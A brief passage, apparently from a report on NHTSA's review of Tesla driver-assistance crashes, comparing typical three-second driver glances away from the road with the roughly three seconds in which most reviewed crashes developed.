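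NHTSA cited a General Motors study in which most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less, whether drivers used adaptive cruise control alone or with automated steering. Most of the Tesla crashes NHTSA reviewed developed within about three seconds, so a driver who glanced away for an ordinary length of time just as the danger appeared could use up nearly all the time available to avoid the crash.
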